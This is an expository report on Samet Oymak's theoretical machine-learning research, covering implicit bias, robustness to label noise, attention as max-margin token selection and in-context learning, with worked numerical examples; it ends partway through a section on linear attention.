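# Samet Oymak on in-context learning, attention and weak-to-strong generalization

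## Samet Oymak's career and his theory of overparameterized learning

Samet Oymak is a machine-learning theorist and an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. He proves theorems about what a trained model converges to and how well it does on new data. In many of his recent papers, he studies how the attention layers of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, come to pick out particular tokens (the units of the input), and how transformers solve a new task from examples in the prompt. In 2025 he and his coauthors published an analysis of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which bears on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Earlier, he worked on problems with more unknowns than data. Infinitely many answers fit such a problem, and the method of calculation decides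 which one comes out, a question he returns to in his later papers.

### Career and research group

Oymak won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2005 and studied at Bilkent University in Turkey until 2009. He then did his PhD at Caltech under Babak Hassibi. His 2015 thesis, on the powers and limits of convex relaxation, won the Wilts Prize for the best thesis in electrical engineering. Oymak's CV of August 2025 lists a postdoctoral year at Berkeley with Benjamin Recht, then more than two and a half years in industry, first as a software engineer at Google and then at the Voleon Group, an investment firm. He taught at UC Riverside from 2018 to 2023 and joined Michigan in August 2023. In August 2025 he became an associate professor there and a visiting researcher at Google. In his short biography, Oymak describes his aim as "finding principled solutions to contemporary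 problems in AI and data science".

Oymak's group is the SOTA Lab (Statistics & Optimization for Trustworthy AI). Several of its students are first authors of the papers most relevant to this report. Mingchen Li, who finished in 2024 and went to Meta, led the work on wrong labels described below. Yingcong Li led much of the work on in-context learning and wrote a Michigan dissertation, *Understanding Language Models* (2025), whose committee Oymak chaired. Emrullah Ildiz is first author of the paper on weak teachers. Oymak's most frequent senior collaborators on the theory papers are Mahdi Soltanolkotabi of the University of Southern California and Christos Thrampoulidis, a coauthor since the Caltech years.

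### More unknowns than equations

A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. The smallest case is one equation with two unknowns, such as x + y = 2. It has infinitely many solutions, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). If the size of a solution is x² + y², the smallest solution is (1, 1), with size 2, while the other two have sizes 4 and 34.

In linear regression, the unknowns are the model's weights, and each training example contributes one equation. The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit every example exactly. Statisticians also call it ridgeless regression because ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, approaches this solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

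Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the equation x + y = 2, with error (x + y − 2)²/2, each step changes x and y by equal amounts. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 1/4, the parameters go to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.75), and every step halves the gap between x + y and 2. They end at (1, 1), the solution closest to (0, 0), although the error has no term that favors small numbers. Starting from (3, 0), they end at (2.5, −0.5), the solution closest to (3, 0). A training method's tendency to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

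Classification replaces the equations with inequalities. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. If the boundary passes through the origin and every point must score at least some fixed amount on its own side, the margin of the nearest point is that amount divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. For a single point at (1, 1), with weights x and y and a required score of at least 2, the constraint is x + y ≥ 2. Its smallest solution is again x = y = 1, which puts the boundary √2 away from the point. Oymak's results on attention rest on this equivalence between the smallest weights and the widest margin.

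### Recovering a signal from too few measurements

An engineer who reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries often knows that most of the entries are zero, but the solution with the smallest sum of squares may not have this property. For example, among the solutions of 2x + y = 2, minimizing the sum of squares gives (0.8, 0.4), which has no zeros, while minimizing the sum of absolute values gives (1, 0). The second problem is convex, which means roughly that it has no false minima where a computer can get stuck. A similar method works for low-rank matrices, minimizing the sum of singular values instead.

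When the measurements are random, success changes abruptly with their number. Below a threshold recovery almost always fails and above it recovery almost always works. Oymak's work with Hassibi aimed at sharp thresholds, exact in the constants as well as in the order of magnitude. A comparison theorem for Gaussian random matrices makes such precision possible. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) credits the original version to Gordon. In the form that *HEDE* (2024), a paper on estimating heritability, uses, it compares two problems:

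$$C(A)=\min_{w}\max_{u}\; u^\top A w+f(w,u)$$

$$L(g,h)=\min_{w}\max_{u}\; \|u\|\,g^\top w+\|w\|\,h^\top u+f(w,u)$$

Here A is an m × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, and g and h are vectors with n and m such entries. The vectors w and u range over closed, bounded sets. For every number t, the probability that C ≤ t is at most twice the probability that L ≤ t, so a problem involving mn random numbers can be studied through one involving only m + n.

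To see how this yields a threshold, let K be the set of unit-length directions that lead away from the true signal without increasing the chosen norm. Recovery can fail only if the measurements can't detect some direction w in K, meaning Aw = 0. The smallest length of Aw over K has the form of C, with f = 0 and u ranging over vectors of length at most one. In the easier problem, the best u points along h, and where the value is positive, it equals the length of h plus the smallest g·w over K. This sum is about √m minus the Gaussian width of K, which is the average of the largest g·w over K. Once m is somewhat larger than the squared width, the easier problem almost certainly has a positive value, so the harder one does too, and recovery works.

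Gordon's inequality only rules out values of C that are too small. *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) added a bound in the other direction, and *HEDE* cites a 2015 conference paper by Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi for the theorem with both directions. The added bound requires convex sets and a function f that is convex in w and concave in u. Under these conditions, the probability that C is at least t is also no more than twice the corresponding probability for L, and if L concentrates near some value, C does too. The 2014 note applies the idea to exact error analysis of methods such as the LASSO, which is least squares with a penalty on absolute values. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) extends it to a general class of estimators that minimize a loss plus a penalty.

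These exact results rely on the assumption of independent Gaussian entries, which few real datasets satisfy. Oymak and the mathematician Joel Tropp studied other kinds of random matrices in a 2017 paper on universality laws.

### Does gradient descent take the shortest path?

The argument for x + y = 2 does not automatically apply to neural networks, because they are nonlinear. For linear regression, gradient descent shrinks the error by a constant factor at every step and takes a nearly straight path to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) proved approximate versions of these three properties for nonlinear models under two conditions.

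Both conditions concern the Jacobian, a table with one row per training example and one column per parameter, whose entries give the change in a prediction for a small change in a parameter. Its singular values must lie between two positive numbers α and β. The lower bound α means that some small change in the parameters can correct any pattern of errors on the training set. The Jacobian must also change little, or smoothly enough for the step size, within a ball around the starting point θ₀. If f(θ) is the list of the model's predictions and y the list of labels, every iterate θ of gradient descent then satisfies

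$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|+\|f(\theta)-y\|\;\le\;\|f(\theta_0)-y\|.$$

The parameters can move away from the start only if the error falls enough to allow it, so they never move farther than 4/α times the initial error. Every perfect fit is at least 1/β times the initial error away from the start. Gradient descent therefore ends at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest perfect fit, and a smaller step size improves that factor to β/α. For x + y = 2, both α and β equal √2, so the ratio is 1 and the path is the shortest possible.

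The result extends to stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. A single step can raise the total error, so the budget argument no longer works. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead tracked the average distance to several points around the start and showed that, with high probability, training never leaves a small neighborhood.

Their theorem for neural networks covers only networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a strictly increasing activation function, trained on no more examples than there are input coordinates. The limit on examples is severe, because a plain linear model can already fit any labels with so few examples if their inputs are linearly independent. They wrote that "there is a huge gap between our result and practical use", since in practice it seems enough for the total number of weights to be about the number of examples.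 They proved nothing about error on new data, but suggested that staying close to the starting point may help explain why large networks generalize.

### Early stopping as protection against wrong labels

Wrong labels are a case in which staying close to the start demonstrably helps. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, began with an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave a fraction of the 50,000 training images random labels and trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters. After 200 passes through the data the network had fitted the bad labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on test images had dropped. When they stopped after a few iterations, test accuracy stayed high. Even with half of the labels randomized, the network's answers on the training images agreed with the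 *true* labels almost 100% of the time. (A random label is right one time in ten, so about 45% of the labels were actually wrong.)

Their 2020 theorem explains this for an idealized dataset. The inputs fall into K clusters of roughly equal size, and every input lies within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's center. Inputs in the same cluster share a true label, a number between −1 and 1, and different true labels differ by at least δ. In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the training labels have been changed. The network has one hidden layer, and training adjusts only the input weights. If the clusters are tight enough, the centers distinct enough and ρ ≤ δ/8, then with high probability gradient descent soon reaches a point where the network gives the true label for every input within ε₀ of a center, including every mislabeled training example. When the centers are well separated, this takes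 at most on the order of K steps. The number of hidden units required depends on the clusters and does not grow with the number of examples.

The mechanism is simplest when all the inputs in a cluster coincide. The network must then give them the same output, and least squares drives that output to the average of their labels. Changing a fraction ρ of the labels shifts the average by at most 2ρ, which is at most δ/4. Since every wrong label is at least δ from the correct one, rounding to the closest label gives the right answer.

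Real inputs in a cluster differ slightly, so a large enough network can eventually fit the wrong labels too. It fits them slowly because examples in one cluster have nearly identical rows in the Jacobian, which therefore has roughly K large singular values and many small ones. Gradient descent corrects errors quickly along the directions with large singular values, which line up with the true labels because those are constant within a cluster. It corrects errors slowly along the directions with small singular values, where most of the corruption lies.

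Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how far the weights must move for a network to overfit. To give two inputs within ε₀ of each other labels that are δ apart, the weights must move by at least the order of δ/ε₀, which is large when clusters are tight. This suggests penalizing distance from the initial weights as an alternative to early stopping.

Their experiments on real data support the theory fairly well. When they computed the Jacobian of a network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, an early-stopped network had clearly higher losses on mislabeled images than on correctly labeled ones when 30% of labels were random. At 50%, the losses of the two groups began to overlap.

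The theorem guarantees much less robustness than the experiments showed, though. Ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1 have δ = 2/9, so the condition ρ ≤ δ/8 allows fewer than 3% wrong labels per cluster, while the digit network tolerated about 45%. The distribution of the wrong labels matters even more for learning from an unreliable supervisor. The proof requires a cap on errors *within every cluster*. If a labeler gets a whole cluster wrong, the average label of that cluster is wrong, and gradient descent learns it as quickly as it would a correct one. A weaker model may well make systematic mistakes of this kind.

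### Other research

ML Anthology's *Oymak, Samet* lists 59 publications on a wide range of topics. With Mingchen Li, Thrampoulidis and others, he designed loss functions for data in which some classes are rare, including AutoBalance, a method that tunes the loss automatically. FedNest, from 2022, handles nested optimization problems when the data are spread across many devices. He also wrote a long series of papers, several with Necmiye Ozay and Yahya Sattar, on how much observation it takes to learn the equations of a dynamical system. His work on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, connects the benefits of starting with a large model to double descent, the pattern in which test error rises as a model grows and then falls again. In meta-learning and continual learning, he studied representations that carry over from old tasks to new ones. TREACLE, from 2024, learns which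 language model to send a question to under a limited budget.

### Grants and public record on AI safety

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $100,000 grant for Oymak's research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully judge unaided. It recommended two other such grants of the same amount, one for Jason Lee at Princeton and one for Dimitris Papailiopoulos at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a frequent coauthor of Oymak's. The funder classified all three grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

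Oymak's CV dates his grant to 2024–2025 and also lists $50,000 from OpenAI's program on agentic systems, for "Monitoring and Oversight of Language Model Agents". The university was still negotiating that contract when he compiled the CV. The two grants make up less than 5% of the $3.15 million that he counts as his share of awarded funding. Most of that $3.15 million came from the National Science Foundation and the US military. More recently, SOTA Lab announced on its homepage, *Statistics & Optimization for Trustworthy AI*, a Coefficient Giving grant with Wei Hu to study abrupt changes during transformer training.

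In 2024 Oymak, Ege Onur Taga, Mingchen Li and Yongqi Chen presented a workshop paper on detecting deliberate errors in a model's mathematical reasoning. His CV lists no interviews, signed statements or talks on AI risk or governance. The 45 invited talks it lists have technical titles, and the most frequent is "Transformers as Support Vector Machines". The CV does not give his views on the dangers of advanced AI or on what governments should do, and a grant to study oversight is not enough to establish them.

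## How attention learns to select tokens

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of its input tokens, and training adjusts the parameters that determine the weights. Oymak and his coauthors asked which parameters gradient descent reaches when many choices would fit the training data. For a single layer, they found that it often reaches the solution of a support vector machine (SVM). This SVM separates the most useful token in each input from the other tokens in the same input, rather than separating one class of inputs from another.

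### Why the weights keep growing

Take an input with T tokens x₁, …, x_T, each a vector of d numbers, and a query vector z. In self-attention the query is itself one of the tokens. Transformers compare tokens with the query through two trainable matrices, the key matrix K and the query matrix Q, which combine into W = KQᵀ. The similarity of token t to the query is xₜᵀWz, and softmax turns the similarities into weights:

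$$s_t=\frac{\exp(x_t^\top Wz)}{\sum_{r=1}^{T}\exp(x_r^\top Wz)},\qquad f=v^\top\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,x_t$$

The vector v is the prediction head, which turns the averaged token into a number f whose sign is the predicted label. The basic theory keeps v fixed and trains only W. The correct label Y is either 1 or −1, and each token xₜ has a score γₜ = Y·vᵀxₜ, which measures how far that token alone would push the prediction toward Y.

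Training increases Y·f, the average of the scores with weights sₜ. This average can equal the highest score only if the best token gets all the weight, but softmax gives every token a positive weight as long as W is finite. A larger W can therefore always lower the loss further, so W has no finite optimum and only its direction can converge.

That direction depends on the tokens that are hardest to suppress. If a token's similarity is lower than the best token's by a gap g, its weight is e⁻ᵍ times the best token's weight. Multiplying W by 10 changes this factor to e⁻¹⁰ᵍ. When W is large, the tokens with the smallest gap account for nearly all the remaining loss, so the best direction for a given size of W is the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. As with ordinary SVMs, this is the direction of the smallest W for which every gap is at least 1. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues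 (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, write the problem as

$$\min_W \|W\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{i,\mathrm{opt}}-x_{i,t})^\top W z_i\ge 1$$

for each of the n training inputs i and every token t other than the highest-scoring one, opt. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose one input has tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first token is optimal, and the query is (1, 0). The constraint involves only the first column of W, whose upper entry must exceed its lower entry by at least 1. The smallest solution is W = [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 0]], which gives the two tokens similarities of 0.5 and −0.5. With the head v = (1, 0) and label 1, the output f equals the first token's attention weight, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

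| Multiple of W | Weight of the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.3151 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.31327 |

The loss approaches 0.31326 but never reaches it. In this example, every gradient is a multiple of [[1, 0], [−1, 0]], so gradient descent starting from zero moves in the SVM direction from the first step. With more tokens and inputs, gradient descent approaches that direction only gradually.

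A token is optimal only for the training labels and the given head. If a watermark predicts the labels of a set of animal pictures better than the animals do, it has the highest score, and the SVM solution selects it.

### Which solution does training reach?

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) had made the first link between attention and SVMs a few months earlier, in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*. They studied a simpler model that replaces Wz with one trainable vector, such as the special classification token that some transformers add to the input. They proved that gradient descent finds the best solution from any starting point, but only for a single training input whose non-optimal tokens all have the same score.

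*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* extended the link to self-attention. Its first theorem shows that, for almost all datasets, the SVM has a solution if d is at least as large as both T − 1 and n. Meeting this condition takes only five dimensions for five inputs of five tokens, but a million for a million inputs, far more than a language model's embeddings have. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a solution may exist in fewer dimensions.

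A second theorem compares training W directly with training K and Q separately, as real transformers do. It concerns the regularization path, which tracks the W with the lowest loss within a size limit as that limit grows. When W is trained directly, the path converges in direction to the SVM solution above. When K and Q are trained separately, the SVM minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, instead of the Frobenius norm. This is because the minimum of (‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F²)/2 for a given product KQᵀ is the nuclear norm of that product. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors low-rank matrices. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a smaller Frobenius norm than one with 1.5 and 0 (about 1.41 against 1.5) but a larger nuclear norm (2 against 1.5). The theorem does not cover gradient descent on K and Q, although gradient descent showed the same bias in simulations.

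Gradient descent can also get stuck on the wrong tokens. Suppose a single trainable number p multiplies the keys of three tokens, 2, 1 and 0, and their scores are 0.5, 0 and 1. Starting from p = 0, gradient descent with small steps lowers p indefinitely and selects the third token, which has the highest score, but starting from any p above about 1.01, it raises p indefinitely and selects the first. The second token has the next-largest key after the first and a lower score. At p = 10 it has about 22,000 times the third token's weight, so suppressing it helps more than suppressing the third token hurts.

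Tarzanagh and colleagues call a selection locally optimal if each selected token scores higher than its closest competitors, the tokens whose gap is exactly 1 in the corresponding SVM solution. They proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of such a solution if W starts large enough and close enough to that direction. They needed stronger conditions to prove convergence to the globally best selection. The first gradient step must separate the optimal tokens from the rest, and later steps must keep them separated.

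In their simulations of 500 random problems at each dimension d, with five inputs of five tokens, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as d grew. It also reached 100% in problems with up to 20 inputs or 20 tokens per input, given enough dimensions. When the global solution had a small margin or did not exist, gradient descent tended toward a local solution with a larger margin. More dimensions probably help because more tokens then have a gap of exactly 1, so a better token is more often among the closest competitors, which rules out a local trap. If every competing token has a gap of exactly 1, W provably grows without bound and the loss has no stationary points. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that this kind of overparameterization guarantees global convergence.

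### Selecting several tokens

With a linear head, attention ends up on one token per input, but a nonlinear head can favor a mixture. One example is a linear head with λ‖x‖² subtracted from its output, where x is the attention-weighted average of the tokens. With λ = 1 and three perpendicular tokens of length 1 that have scores 1, 0 and −1, the best weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. To keep the first two weights in a ratio of three to one, the similarities of those tokens must differ by log 3, about 1.10. For the third weight to approach 0, its token's similarity must fall below the other two by a gap that grows without limit.

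Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore proposed that W has a finite part, which sets the proportions among the selected tokens, and a growing part, which suppresses the others. The growing part follows an SVM direction that requires equal similarity among the selected tokens and a gap of at least 1 to the rest. They tested this formula on small problems with a nonlinear head, and in the higher dimensions its average correlation with the trained W exceeded 0.99. They excluded runs in which any token's weight was between one in a million and one in a thousand, so the test covered only runs that clearly separated selected from suppressed tokens. In a separate test with ten tokens, the layer selected one token at λ = 0 and all ten once λ exceeded about 2. The formula became less accurate as the layer selected more tokens.

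In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this decomposition for models that predict the next token. For each possible last token, they take the training sequences that end in it and draw arrows from the actual next token to the other tokens in the sequence. If arrows lead from one token to another but no path leads back, the first token has higher priority. Tokens that can reach each other have equal priority.

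Suppose every training sequence contains a and b once each and ends in k. In three out of four sequences the next token is a, and in the fourth it is b. Arrows run both ways between a and b, but none leave k. Gradient descent then drives the weight of k toward zero and gives a and b weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Li and colleagues call the first effect hard retrieval and the second soft composition:

$$W\approx C\cdot W_{\text{hard}}+W_{\text{soft}},\qquad C\to\infty$$

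This result holds from any starting point, because the logarithmic loss and the assumptions about the head make the training problem convex. In 100 random problems with a vocabulary of six tokens, the correlation between W and the predicted direction averaged 0.987 after 4,000 steps. When no two tokens had equal priority, it exceeded 0.99. But the assumptions are strong. The head must give each token's embedding a value of 1 for that token and 0 for every other, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The next token must also be one that appears in the input. Li and colleagues again found runs that ended at local solutions when they used squared loss or a more general head.

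### Attention as a Markov chain with memory

A model that can only repeat tokens from its context may get stuck in a loop. Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, studied how. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. They showed that under nearly the same assumptions about the head, one self-attention layer without position information is equivalent to a Markov chain adjusted for the context. If the last token is i and the base chain moves from i to j with probability πᵢⱼ, the layer generates j with probability

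$$P(j)=\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\pi_{ik}}$$

where mⱼ is the fraction of the context that consists of token j. Let the context be 1, 2, 1 and the base probabilities from token 1 be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The adjusted probabilities are about 0.57, 0.43 and 0. Token 3 was the most likely in the base chain, but the layer can't generate it because it is not in the context.

Each generated token joins the context and raises its own future probability. Ildiz and colleagues analyzed this feedback for two tokens, where the base chain always generates the weaker one with probability p < 1/2. For large t, the weaker token's expected share of the text after t steps is below t^(−q), with q = 1 − p/(1 − p). If p = 0.4, then q = 1/3, and the bound after a million steps is 1%, compared with 40% under the base chain. The weaker token still appears infinitely often, but ever more rarely. They offer this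 as an explanation for repetitive text from language models, and give the example of an answer in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, soon repeats one sentence over and over. The match is suggestive, but GPT-2, unlike the model they analyzed, has many layers and can generate words that are not in its prompt.

They also asked whether someone could recover the layer's weights from its answers to prompts. With enough independent prompts, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to K²/n, where K is the vocabulary size and n is the number of prompts. For every token that can come last, the prompts ending in it must together contain the whole vocabulary. Otherwise some transition probabilities stay unknown, however many answers one collects.

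### Trainable heads and shorter training

These results may not carry over to deployed models, which have many layers, train all their parameters together and stop training after a finite time. The head is fixed because a flexible head could fit the labels by itself, and the result would then reveal little about attention. Other papers train the head too, or describe what attention has learned after a finite number of steps.

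Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, gave the first rate of convergence. They analyzed normalized gradient descent, which divides each step by the length of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink when the softmax is almost saturated. If the tokens are nearly perpendicular and the non-optimal tokens in each input have equal scores, W converges to the global SVM direction from any initial direction. After t steps, its correlation with that direction is at least 1 minus a constant times t^(−3/4). They also proved convergence when the head trains together with W, for a particular model of random data, but in that case the bound on the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

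Attention can find the relevant tokens much sooner than this. In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) studied prompt-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model by training a few vectors added to its input while keeping the original weights fixed. In their data model, each relevant token contains a marker of relevance and a signal of the label, while the other tokens contain noise. Three gradient steps, each on fresh data, are enough. The first gives the prediction head a rough estimate of the label signal, the second turns the prompt vector toward the relevance marker, and the third retrains the prediction head on the tokens that the prompt now selects. If the marker is strong enough, the error is small, and the number of examples needed grows about linearly with the dimension.

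They also constructed cases in which this prompt-based attention is perfectly accurate while ordinary self-attention is not. In half of the inputs, the irrelevant tokens carry a strong label signal with the wrong sign. Prompt-based attention ignores these tokens, but self-attention that pools its outputs mixes them in and does no better than chance. On a related dataset, attention without the softmax is at most 75% accurate. These comparisons use single layers and data designed to make the methods perform differently.

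Experiments with a full image model gave more mixed results. A pretrained network's accuracy was 80.43% on its original task but 17.97% on small photographs placed inside larger ImageNet pictures. Retraining all 5.4 million parameters worked better than training prompts with all 50,000 training images, but the best prompt method worked better with 5,000 or 1,000 images.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, asked where useful token embeddings come from. For each token, they count its occurrences in positive texts, subtract those in negative texts, and divide by the total number of tokens. A token with 30 positive and 10 negative occurrences among 10,000 tokens gets 0.002. From random initial embeddings, a single gradient step moves each token's embedding along the head v by an amount proportional to this number, plus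 a small error. They then freeze the embeddings and train only the vector that controls attention. If every text has exactly one token that occurs only in texts with the same label, and the other tokens are uninformative, attention must select all of these informative tokens. If the attention vector's direction converges, it converges to a maximum-margin solution. The proof does not require training to start close to the solution.

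The theorem's requirements are far from practical, though. The first step size must be at least 4n²T², and the required dimension grows with the sixteenth power of that step size. Even two texts of two tokens each would require more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions. Under the theorem, attention could also still select some uninformative tokens, which Wu and colleagues could rule out only under a further condition.

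### Evidence from larger models

Wu and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. They trained all the parameters together on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. On both datasets, the embeddings of words typical of positive or negative reviews aligned with the head according to their sentiment, and attention favored words strongly typical of either. A two-layer model showed the same pattern, although its final training loss was around 10⁻⁵, compared with around 10⁻¹ for one layer. But word counts cannot explain how a model handles "not good". Wu and colleagues conjecture that in deeper models the early layers capture such relations between words and the later layers classify the resulting combinations.

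The growth of W also suggested a change to the transformer architecture. A large W makes attention sharp, but some queries need sharper attention than others. In *Selective Attention*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Hinton" and "Scientist", which have similar meanings, although "Hinton" should attend to a narrower context. They measure the sharpness available to a query q by the length of Wᵀq. If two query vectors of length 1 are 0.1 apart and need Wᵀq to have lengths of 10 and 2, W must have a norm of at least (10 − 2)/0.1 = 80. Their selective attention multiplies each query by its own learned factor, so a norm of 1 is enough, with factors of 10 and 2.

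In its more efficient form, the method adds less than 0.5% to the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model, from scratch with and without the query factors. Without them, the average norm of W was about three times as large, yet attention was less concentrated. They also report better results on language benchmarks for GPT-2, Pythia and two generations of Llama. The comparison supports the argument that ordinary attention needs large weights to be selective, but it does not show whether W in these models points in an SVM direction.

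## In-context learning as an algorithm run on the prompt

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. For instance, a language model given the words "berry, baya, apple, manzana, banana" can continue with "plátano". Oymak and his coauthors asked what procedure turns such examples into an answer, and how well that procedure works on new data.

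### The prompt as a training set

In *Transformers as Algorithms*, Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023) treat the examples in a prompt as a small training set. An ordinary learning algorithm, such as least squares, takes a dataset S and returns a predictor. A transformer takes S together with a new input x and returns a prediction, TF(S, x). With S fixed, the transformer is also a predictor, f_S(x) = TF(S, x), and a different S gives a different predictor. Pretraining selects the map from S to f_S.

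It does so with T tasks of n examples each. The model predicts every label from the examples before it, so a sequence of 40 examples supplies 40 training sets, of sizes 0 to 39. Models trained on only ten of the 40 positions failed to learn linear regression, even at those ten positions, while training on all 40 worked.

Li and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on millions of random regression tasks with 20 inputs. When the labels were noisy, its error on new tasks matched that of the best ridge regression. When some of the true weights were typically larger than others, it matched a regression tuned to those differences. Ordinary least squares did worse in both cases because it doesn't use the noise level or the typical sizes of the weights, both of which the transformer had learned in pretraining.

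### How stability enters the bound

The main theorem bounds the excess risk on the T pretraining tasks, measured here against the best algorithm that the architecture can express. It requires algorithmic stability: replacing one of m examples in the prompt may change the expected loss by at most K/m. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk R then satisfies, for every ε > 0,

$$R\;\le\;2\,(1+K\log n)\left(\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{c\,nT}\right)^{1/2}+\;4L\varepsilon.$$

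Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, c is a constant, and N(ε) is the number of algorithms needed to approximate every algorithm in the class to within ε. For a model with p parameters, the bound is roughly √(p/(nT)), up to logarithmic factors.

The T in the denominator is easy to get because the tasks are independent, but the n is harder because the first example in a prompt influences every later prediction. Without stability, changing the first of 100 examples could completely change all 100 losses, and the sequence would then count as little more than one observation. Stability limits the change in the loss after j examples to K/j, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2. With K = 1, the average loss can therefore move by at most about 0.06 instead of 1. The proof reveals the examples one at a time and adds up these small changes with a standard inequality for random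 sequences.

Do transformers have this property? Li and colleagues proved that replacing an example other than the query changes the output of a D-layer transformer by at most

$$\frac{2}{2m-1}\left((1+\Gamma)e^{\Gamma}\right)^D$$

if the inputs and the other weight matrices have norm at most 1 and the attention matrices have norm at most Γ/2. The 1/m shape is right, but the constant is enormous. With Γ = 1 and 12 layers it is about 670 million, so the guarantee is empty for prompts of any realistic length. Stability can also fail if Γ grows like log m, which is awkward given the results above in which training enlarges the attention weights without limit.

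The experiments are more reassuring. Li and colleagues built prompts from linear functions, sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks, then replaced one example in each prompt with another that had a flipped label. Beyond a certain prompt length, the damage shrank as the prompt grew, but the prompts were too short to show whether it shrank like 1/m.

### Trajectories and unseen tasks

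A prompt can also be a trajectory of a dynamical system, in which each state is a function of the previous one plus noise. The model predicts the next state. Changing one noise term changes every later state, so the system must be stable too. Two trajectories with different starting points but the same noise must converge at least as fast as Cρᵐ, where m is the number of steps and ρ < 1. The same bound then holds with K multiplied by a constant proportional to C/(1 − ρ), which becomes ten times as large when ρ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

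The theorem assumes that the prompt contains the full state. In the experiment, the transformer received only four numbers computed from a ten-dimensional state, and it still predicted better than least squares did using the last one to four observations. Its advantage over well-tuned ridge regression was much smaller.

For tasks that were not in pretraining, more data per task eventually stops helping, because the T pretraining tasks are only a sample of all possible tasks. The number of pretraining tasks needed seems to depend on the difficulty of the tasks and hardly at all on the size of the model. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models with 0.15, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters performed about equally well. In dimensions d = 5, 10 and 20, the error curves nearly coincided whenever n/d and T/d² were the same. Standard theory instead suggests an additional error of about √(p/T), which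 would mean that larger models need more pretraining tasks.

They suspect an implicit bias in pretraining but have no proof. The problem also requires fewer than d² tasks. In 20 dimensions, where d² is 400, a method that estimates the typical weights directly came close to optimal with 60 tasks.

### One layer performs one gradient step

Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, worked out which algorithm pretraining selects in the simplest case. Their model is one layer of linear attention, which drops the softmax. If X has one row per example and y lists the labels, the trained layer predicts

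$$\hat y=x^\top W X^\top y$$

for a query x, where W is a learned matrix. Gradient descent on the squared error Σ(yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² leads to the same formula. At β = 0 the gradient is −2Xᵀy, so one step of size 1/2 gives β = Xᵀy. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix W first, which is called preconditioning, gives β = WXᵀy and hence the prediction above.

Li and colleagues proved that the best such layer and the best single preconditioned step have the same expected error. Earlier proofs by other groups required the inputs to be independent of the task. Their proof allows dependence, as long as the distribution is symmetric enough that all its odd moments are zero.

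Suppose the labels have no noise, and the inputs and the true weights β have independent standard Gaussian entries. By symmetry, the best W is a multiple c of the identity matrix I. The average of XᵀX is nI and the average of its square is n(n + d + 1)I, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(I-cX^\top X)\beta\|^2=d-2cnd+c^2nd(n+d+1).$$

The minimum is at c = 1/(n + d + 1), where the error equals d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). For d = 10 this gives:

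| Examples n | Error of one gradient step | Error of the minimum-norm interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0 |

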